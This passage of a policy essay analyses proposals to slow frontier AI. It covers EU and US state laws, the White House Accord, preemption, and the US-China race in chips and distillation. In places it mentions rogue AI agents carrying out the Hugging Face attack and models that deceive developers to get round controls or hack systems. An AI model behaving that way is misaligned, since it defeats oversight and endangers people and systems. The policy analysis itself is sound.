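There is also a limit to how much time one company can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival. If it delays a model by six weeks, the world gets that level of capability six weeks later. If it delays by six months, the rival gets there first, so the world gains only three months and Anthropic loses its lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which would require the other leading developers to slow down as well, under either a law that binds them or an agreement that the government has protected.

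## Whether democracies can agree on common safety standards

A law that bound every frontier developer would avoid the antitrust problem, but developers sell the same models in dozens of countries. Amodei's second step therefore depends on democratic governments asking developers for roughly the same things. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had rules for frontier developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The rules and the accord overlap more than the disputes between the US government, the EU and the states would suggest.

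### The laws in Europe and three American states

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest, because it covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break these rules.

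A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

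California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

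California requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it doesn't set a safety standard of its own. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its framework. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. But developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days, and a new state office will oversee them.

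In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described these two laws and Illinois' SB 315 as an emerging consensus. The blueprint would turn their requirements into a federal law that includes a yearly audit by an independent third party. California and New York don't require an audit, so that requirement seems to come from Illinois.

### What six companies promised Trump

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is only Trump's new name for AI. An executive order he signed the same day tells federal agencies to use the term and, for now, gives it the same legal meaning as AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

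The Accord is one page long and describes four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full. Each company promises to:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
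2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

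Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the results to the public or the government.

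On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on some dates. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

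This is more than many voluntary pledges produce in ten weeks. However, each company should have an auditor a month before it has minimum standards to be audited against, which is an odd order. The signatories will also write those standards themselves.

Enforcement could still come from regulators and lawsuits. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC could punish a company for failing to keep a public promise. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be plainly deceiving people, but it would be harder to prove that a company lacked the "robust" controls it promised. Arnold & Porter add that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer for negligence might then ask why it had no outside auditor when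 its competitors did.

The table compares the Accord with the four laws. A dash means that OpenAI's blueprint gives no figure.

| Rules | Who must comply | What developers must test or assess | Whether outsiders check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Under the code, usually yes, with exceptions. The Commission can also test models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can order a model off the market |
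| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use, by the company's own published methods | Not required. Companies must disclose how far they use outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No required audit, but a state office oversees developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
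| Illinois SB 315 (OpenAI) | Large frontier developers | Severe risks, much as in the other two states | Apparently a yearly independent audit | — |
| White House Accord | Six companies that chose to sign | Capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | None |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But European enforcement is only a few months old, and a large fine on an American developer would start a dispute with the US government.

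The difference between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations matters little for today's leading models, which exceed both. It mainly affects companies trying to catch up.

A more serious gap is in what counts as an incident. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and California treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which could be disputed. OpenAI's blueprint, written in June before the attack, would have companies report incidents "involving deployed models", but most of the agents in July ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A common standard that copied the existing definitions might therefore miss the Hugging Face attack, even though that attack did the most to create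 demand for a standard.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can make its law a ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If the law were a ceiling, New York could no longer require reports within 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York could keep that rule, but developers in a state that allowed 30 days would have to report within 15.

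Opponents of state AI regulation first tried to remove state rules without replacing them with a federal safety law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House says the order protects innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules.

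A president can pressure state legislators even though he can't repeal state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader, a Republican like Trump, that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

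OpenAI's blueprint offers states more in return. It would make the state requirements federal law and have CAISI test the most capable models before public release. Congress would displace state laws on frontier safety only once both were in place, and states could still legislate on matters such as protecting young people and the environment. The argument for this is reasonable, since a rogue AI agent will not stay within one state, and fifty legislatures can't all hire people who understand frontier models.

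The federal tests would be weak, though. CAISI could recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments." A developer could ignore the advice if it published the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. A company would have little reason to help CAISI finish quickly, and an administration that disliked testing could defeat it by underfunding the agency. In exchange for these tests, states would give up their power to go further.

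Two days after the blueprint appeared, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze in a House draft, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

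The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed.

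Amodei supported a floor eleven days later, writing that states "should be free to go further in most areas", as thezvi quotes him. thezvi would let federal law override state law on matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but not on frontier models. This is almost the reverse of how OpenAI would divide federal and state authority. Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but his division is closer to OpenAI's. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

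The industry mainly argues that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But those cover every use of AI, while OpenAI's consensus on frontier safety includes only three state laws, and OpenAI calls the states' approaches "harmonized". The industry's argument is therefore weakest on frontier safety, where OpenAI wants to stop states from legislating.

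A floor also requires somebody to decide which of two laws is stricter, which won't always be obvious. One state might require yearly audits and allow 15 days to report an incident, while a federal law requires reports in three days and no audits. Judging each duty separately would solve most such cases. In this example, the developer would have to undergo yearly audits and report incidents within three days.

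The preemption dispute leaves other democracies without a settled US federal standard to match. They could align their laws with California's law, but Congress might preempt it.

### What governments already do together

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work well and avoids the word "safety", which the Trump administration had already dropped when it renamed its own institute CAISI.

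The network's members have run joint tests, the first in 2024 using Meta's Llama 3.1. A later test examined whether AI agents could leak sensitive data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. These exercises are partly about testing methods, because if two institutes test the same model and get different scores, neither can rely on the other's results, and a capability threshold that both countries adopted would mean different things in each. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that the network could eventually help governments check whether others are keeping agreed safeguards. But the network has no authority over companies, and its members can test only what developers give them or release publicly.

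The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary reporting framework for the G7. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to take part in 2025. The shared questions make companies easier to compare, but nobody verifies the answers.

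The closest cooperation is between the British AI Security Institute and American developers. The institute has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release, sometimes alongside CAISI. In 2025, CAISI found security flaws that could have let an attacker take over computers OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was using, and the British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. That September, Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a technology deal that included joint AI work by the two countries' research and standards bodies, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025).

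Britain has the expertise for a common standard but no law to enforce one. The government promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. A developer that refused to let the AI Security Institute test its next model would break no British law on frontier AI. Few have had reason to refuse so far, because the institute is useful to them and can't stop a release.

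### Washington's dislike of European rules

The Trump administration objects to the EU's rules and to international rules in general. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said America would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. A year later, at a summit in India, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

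The administration does pursue common principles when they match its own preferences. In 2026 all the members of the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed the American-backed Carolina Principles, which favour light, sector-by-sector regulation of AI and discourage new regulatory agencies. The principles are not binding, but they weigh against creating a common frontier regulator. Their endorsement also shows that a text can win nearly universal support if it requires very little.

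American companies have been more accommodating than their government. Five of the six that signed the Accord develop frontier models, and four of those five had already signed at least the safety chapter of the European code. They had commercial reasons to sign, since Europe is a large market and a company that writes one safety framework can reuse much of it. Common standards could spread this way without a treaty, as developers adopt the strictest rule they can't avoid and then find it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere.

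That works for documents and tests, which a company has to produce only once. It would work less well for a limit on capability. A company that found a European limit too strict could keep its newest model out of Europe, losing customers there, and still sell it and use it for research at home without delay.

### Who belongs, and what they would want

Nearly all the frontier developers in democracies are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are some way behind. In practice, a limit on the pace of frontier AI in democracies would be an American limit that other countries supported.

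This makes it less important which countries count as democracies, and existing groups have not applied a strict test. Singapore, which the American organisation Freedom House rates only "partly free", helped found the network of institutes, and Pax Silica includes two Gulf monarchies. For pacing, a better test might be where the computing power is. If American companies could train their largest models in a Gulf state that had not accepted the common rules, the rules would have a gap whether or not that state held elections.

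The coalition Amodei proposes would share chips only with members that reject using AI for repression, but some countries with the money and energy to host large data centres are authoritarian. He doesn't say whether these countries could receive chips before meeting the coalition's standards.

Middle powers, countries with some influence but no prospect of leading in AI themselves, have other priorities. They want access to the best models and enough computing power of their own that neither the US government nor a single company can cut them off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the companies that run the largest data centres. The White House's June ban on two Anthropic models makes their fear of being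 cut off plausible.

In return, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can offer equipment, materials and memory that their companies make and that are needed to build advanced chips, while other countries can offer minerals or cheap energy. Recent agreements are mostly about exchanging these things. The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to a reliable supply chain and demand for energy and critical minerals. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, describes critical minerals, energy, computing power and chip manufacturing as the "physical backbone" of AI and calls for an approach that promotes innovation.

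A partner that joined to get more AI sooner may not welcome a plan to slow it down. It would probably ask for guaranteed access to existing models during the slowdown and a say in the rules, so that American companies did not keep the best models for themselves while everyone else waited. Access would be fairly easy to grant under Amodei's speed limit, since developers could keep selling their models. An American president would find it harder to grant a say in the rules, but without it, the other democracies would be in much the same position as China, which complains of being given rules that others wrote.

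### Where the rules overlap

The existing rules overlap enough to support a modest common standard. All of them call for frontier developers to assess their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to have procedures for dealing with what they find. The four laws also call for developers to publish or disclose some information about their methods and to report serious incidents. A common standard could use the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test for the heaviest duties, adopt New York's 72-hour deadline, and define an incident broadly enough to include attacks by unreleased models.

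Outside checks are the next most promising element. The EU, Illinois and the Accord all provide for them in some form, though the evaluators' access depends on contracts that differ greatly between companies. OpenAI wants common auditing standards so that one audit can satisfy several governments. This would save companies money and reduce duplicate work for scarce evaluators, so it may be the easiest improvement to agree on. But one careless audit could then mislead several governments.

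There is much less agreement about who can stop a company. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but the Accord's signatories answer only to their own boards, and even the federal government's testers would have no veto under OpenAI's blueprint.

None of these rules limits the pace of progress or requires the waiting period that Amodei proposes, though they might delay a particular release. A company could double its training compute every few months, use each model to build the next as soon as it was ready, and still comply, as long as it wrote the reports, ran the tests and met its own standard for safeguards.

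The European code comes closest. Its signatories must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and develop or sell a model only if its risks are within those limits. This is the basic structure of Amodei's fifth principle, and several of the largest American developers have already accepted it. But each company chooses its own limits. Using the code to pace development would require a public authority to set the limits, and if that authority were in Brussels, the present American government would almost certainly treat the decision as an attack on American companies.

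## Whether slowing down would cost the United States its lead over China

A law that bound every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. His plan therefore depends on slowing China as well.

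### How many months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. It also reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. That figure doesn't measure the gap between the two countries because, although most of the strongest open models are Chinese, some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

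Other figures cover narrower skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute, compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on cyber tasks. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Newer results do not continue this apparently rapid catch-up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, and a September estimate of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Because the tests differ, these results don't show that the gap has widened.

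The gap may be larger than any of these. Epoch dates a model from its public release, but American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests that developers cannot prepare for. The private tests may somewhat overstate the gap, though, because the outside companies that host Chinese models for them sometimes run the models badly.

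In May, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China by "at least several months", and thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. Anthropic has reasons to favour both a low and a high estimate, since a small lead strengthens its case for export controls and a large one its case that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

A lag given in months can also mean two different things. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. Published estimates nearly always give the first number because it requires no forecast, but the second matters more for judging the effect of a slowdown. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its capabilities index, and OpenAI took more than eight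 months to gain about that many points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A follower moving at OpenAI's pace would therefore have needed about eight months to reach the frontier, not four.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. It is an illustration, not a forecast by Amodei or any of these researchers. Suppose American developers move at a fraction *f* of their normal pace for *T* months, while Chinese developers move at a fraction *g* of theirs, and the two normal paces are the same. If the American lead starts at *L* months, then:

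delay gained = (1 − *f*) × *T*

lead remaining = *L* − (*g* − *f*) × *T*

If American developers work at half pace for a year and China doesn't slow down, the world gains six months and the American lead shrinks by the same amount. A seven-month lead would fall to one month, and a four-month lead would turn into a two-month lead for China.

Amodei wants a delay of at least a year, and a one-year delay would take 24 months at half pace. The table shows the US lead in months at the end of that period, with a minus sign where China would be ahead.

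| Lead at the start | China at full pace | China at 80% | China at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −8 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 months | −5 | about 0 | 3 |
| 9 months | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 months | 0 | 5 | 8 |

For the United States to keep any lead after a twelve-month delay, China's pace would have to fall below about 67% of normal if the lead is four months, and below about 79% if it is seven. Chinese developers would have to lose more than eight months in the first case and more than five in the second, which is the delay minus the lead. Under Amodei's rule, if they lose no time, the American lead shrinks by the full length of the delay, however gradual the slowdown. The measures he has actually taken would shorten the lead only a little. If every leading American developer copied Anthropic's six-week postponement, the United States would give up less than a month and a half of its lead.

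The calculation does not specify what would halve a developer's pace. Halving its computing power probably would not, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so on that estimate each doubling adds a little over three months, and a one-off halving of American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. A limit on how fast compute may grow would shorten it more, since the loss would build up every year.

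ChinaTalk also considers a policy in which companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model. China would get access to new American models later, so the American lead might survive or even grow. This option best protects the lead, but it does little about the danger that prompted Amodei's essay. Delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

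Much ordinary safety regulation would hardly affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that testing whether a model can attack infrastructure or help build biological weapons costs very little compared with training it. Opponents who say any regulation would hand victory to China are therefore wrong about rules of this kind, though they have a better case against a long slowdown.

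### Chips

The United States can affect China's pace most directly through the supply of chips. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute but "meaningfully lags only on compute".

America's lead in compute is large by every measure, though the measures differ. ChinaTalk estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites a study that puts America's advantage over China's whole AI sector at about 11 times if Washington tightens its restrictions. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share could halve without any fall in its own production if Nvidia doubled its output. Feith (2026) told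 senators in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

Chinese companies have found ways around the export controls. Anthropic's paper mentions federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia through a loophole that allows remote access.

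Washington has also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Lawfare reports that Beijing both approved and restricted imports of these chips. That probably limited how much the decision helped Chinese developers, but the limit was partly Beijing's choice. An American plan that relies on slowing China would be weak if H200s stayed out of Chinese data centres mainly because China wanted to support its own chipmakers.

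Critics of the export controls say they encourage China to develop its own chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and customers to improve its chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that those programmes have not produced enough advanced chips. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Anthropic benefits from the controls, but the Chinese executive has little reason to exaggerate their effect unless he hopes to get them lifted.

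There is some evidence that Chinese chips are catching up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory, improved by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, against 13% for other chips. Nvidia's B200 still had almost twice the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a gap that would take about seven years to close at those average rates. But progress comes in jumps, and Epoch thinks parity is possible as soon as the next generation, unless controls on advanced memory prevent it.

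Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls may slow China for two or three years but leave it with a stronger chip industry later. That would help the United States keep its lead through a 24-month slowdown, but would not give it the wider lead from which Amodei hopes to bargain after three to five years.

China could also make better use of its chips by combining its AI projects. An older forecast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, describes a scenario in which China puts 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The leading American project would then have at most twice the compute of the leading Chinese one, an advantage worth about three months on the Institute for Progress's scale. The forecast still predicts that the United States will keep a modest compute lead. But a slowdown might persuade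 Beijing to combine its projects if it looked like a chance to overtake the United States.

### Distillation and theft

Chinese developers are closer to American ones than their compute would predict, partly because they learn from American models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the compute gap alone would put them 13 months behind, and that distillation (training on the outputs of American models) recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is slightly larger, because followers can also buy older training data at a fraction of its original price and copy techniques that others have shown to work.

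The known campaigns are large. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting data from Claude through about 16 million exchanges. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. A campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million exchanges. ChinaTalk notes that the campaigns focused on agentic coding, which matters because AI research is mostly software work.

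If the estimate of 6.5 months is right, ending distillation completely would protect a seven-month lead during a year's delay, because that requires slowing China by only five months. In the table's terms, China's pace over the 24 months would fall to about 73%. Ending distillation would not protect a four-month lead, and a half-successful effort, which would slow China by about three months, would protect neither lead.

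OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A model can also learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. In coding, a model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, so a developer can copy those actions and run the code to check that it works.

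The value of distillation is also uncertain. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Chinese companies distil because it is cheap and convenient. If they couldn't, they could pay Chinese experts to write the data instead. On this view, blocking distillation would raise their costs but delay them by far less than six months. This may well be right, because the Institute for Progress had little evidence to calibrate its estimate, and much of that came from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

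Distillation helps a follower keep up, but stealing a model's weights would bring it level with that model at once, and no restriction on its later pace would undo that. Amodei's six-week delay, which is partly meant to protect weights, therefore makes sense even for someone who cares only about the race. If a theft would erase a seven-month lead, the delay is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, because Anthropic's delay does not hold back other American developers. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, so chip controls help here too.

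### The three bills

In November Amodei asked Washington to block shipments of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The three bills he endorsed would do part of what he wants.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would write the existing limits on the most advanced chips into law. It would allow sales of other advanced chips only if they did not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills. The Chip Security Act, which the same committee approved unanimously in March, would require advanced chips to carry technology that verifies their location, to make smuggling harder. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen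 AI Chip Export Controls*, the MATCH Act would stop China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers.

In July, senators reportedly put all three bills into an amendment to the annual defence bill. Semafor reported in late August that the White House opposed them, while three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep them in the final text. The Senate had not begun debating its version of the defence bill by early November, and at the end of that month Amodei was still asking Congress to pass the three bills. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. None of the three bills seems to have become law by then.

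Even if the bills pass, they would take time to work. Chips already in China will keep running, and the location checks would apply only to new chips. As their supporters describe them, the bills cover chips and equipment but not Chinese companies' rental of American chips abroad, which may be the largest gap. A slowdown that began in early 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on controls much like the present ones, under which Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of American ones.

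Trump cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter regulation, but his White House opposes the bills meant to stop it from catching up.

### What China would do with less to copy

If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American developers should slow Chinese ones too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes several ways that followers benefit from a leader's progress. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though little about it was public. Several developers also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own.

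ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States if it could not follow, and that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. It also suggests that the United States could regulate without an agreement with Beijing.

This argument gives more reason to doubt that China would race ahead than that it would catch up. If American developers stopped tomorrow, Chinese developers would still have about seven months' worth of American progress to learn from. They would run out of things to copy only as they drew level, and would then have to rely on their own, much smaller, supply of compute. thezvi makes a similar distinction when he says the American lead is especially large when measured by China's ability to push the frontier a long way itself.

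China's dependence on American models may not last. CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, warns that each generation of distilled models gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI is becoming able to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If Chinese models become good enough to do much of the work of AI research, China will need American models less, so American restraint will do less to slow its progress. If the United States is going to slow down, this is a reason to do it sooner.

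### What a few months are worth

A lead in models can give defenders time, even though, as Bauschard argues, it is not the same as military superiority. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Firefox users are safer if they install those fixes before an attacker has an equivalent model. A seven-month lead gives defenders seven months to do this, but a year at half pace would reduce the lead to one month.

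ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. If he was right, defenders will have had less than nine months to prepare after Anthropic first shared Mythos with partners in April.

A follower can also do harm without catching up. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes that were already public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The United States' lead in models did not prevent this. Dangers of this kind depend on how capable the follower's models are and how quickly people install fixes. Widening the lead by slowing China would help with both, since it would delay the dangerous model and leave more time to prepare, but widening it by speeding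 up American development might help with neither.

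## Whether an agreement with China could be reached and checked

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep discussing AI's risks. According to American officials, the two presidents had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The two countries had not agreed to slow anything down. Amodei's third step would need an agreement to slow down and a way for each government to check that the other was keeping it. Checking is fairly easy for some rules, but nobody has yet built the technology to check others.

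### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that November that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

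In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. He wanted to start from American practices and values and "then roll those out to the world". Beijing objects to a similar approach in Amodei's plan.

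By September AI had become part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the discussion. This puts AI on the agenda of senior officials who meet often, but it also means a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt talks about rogue agents.

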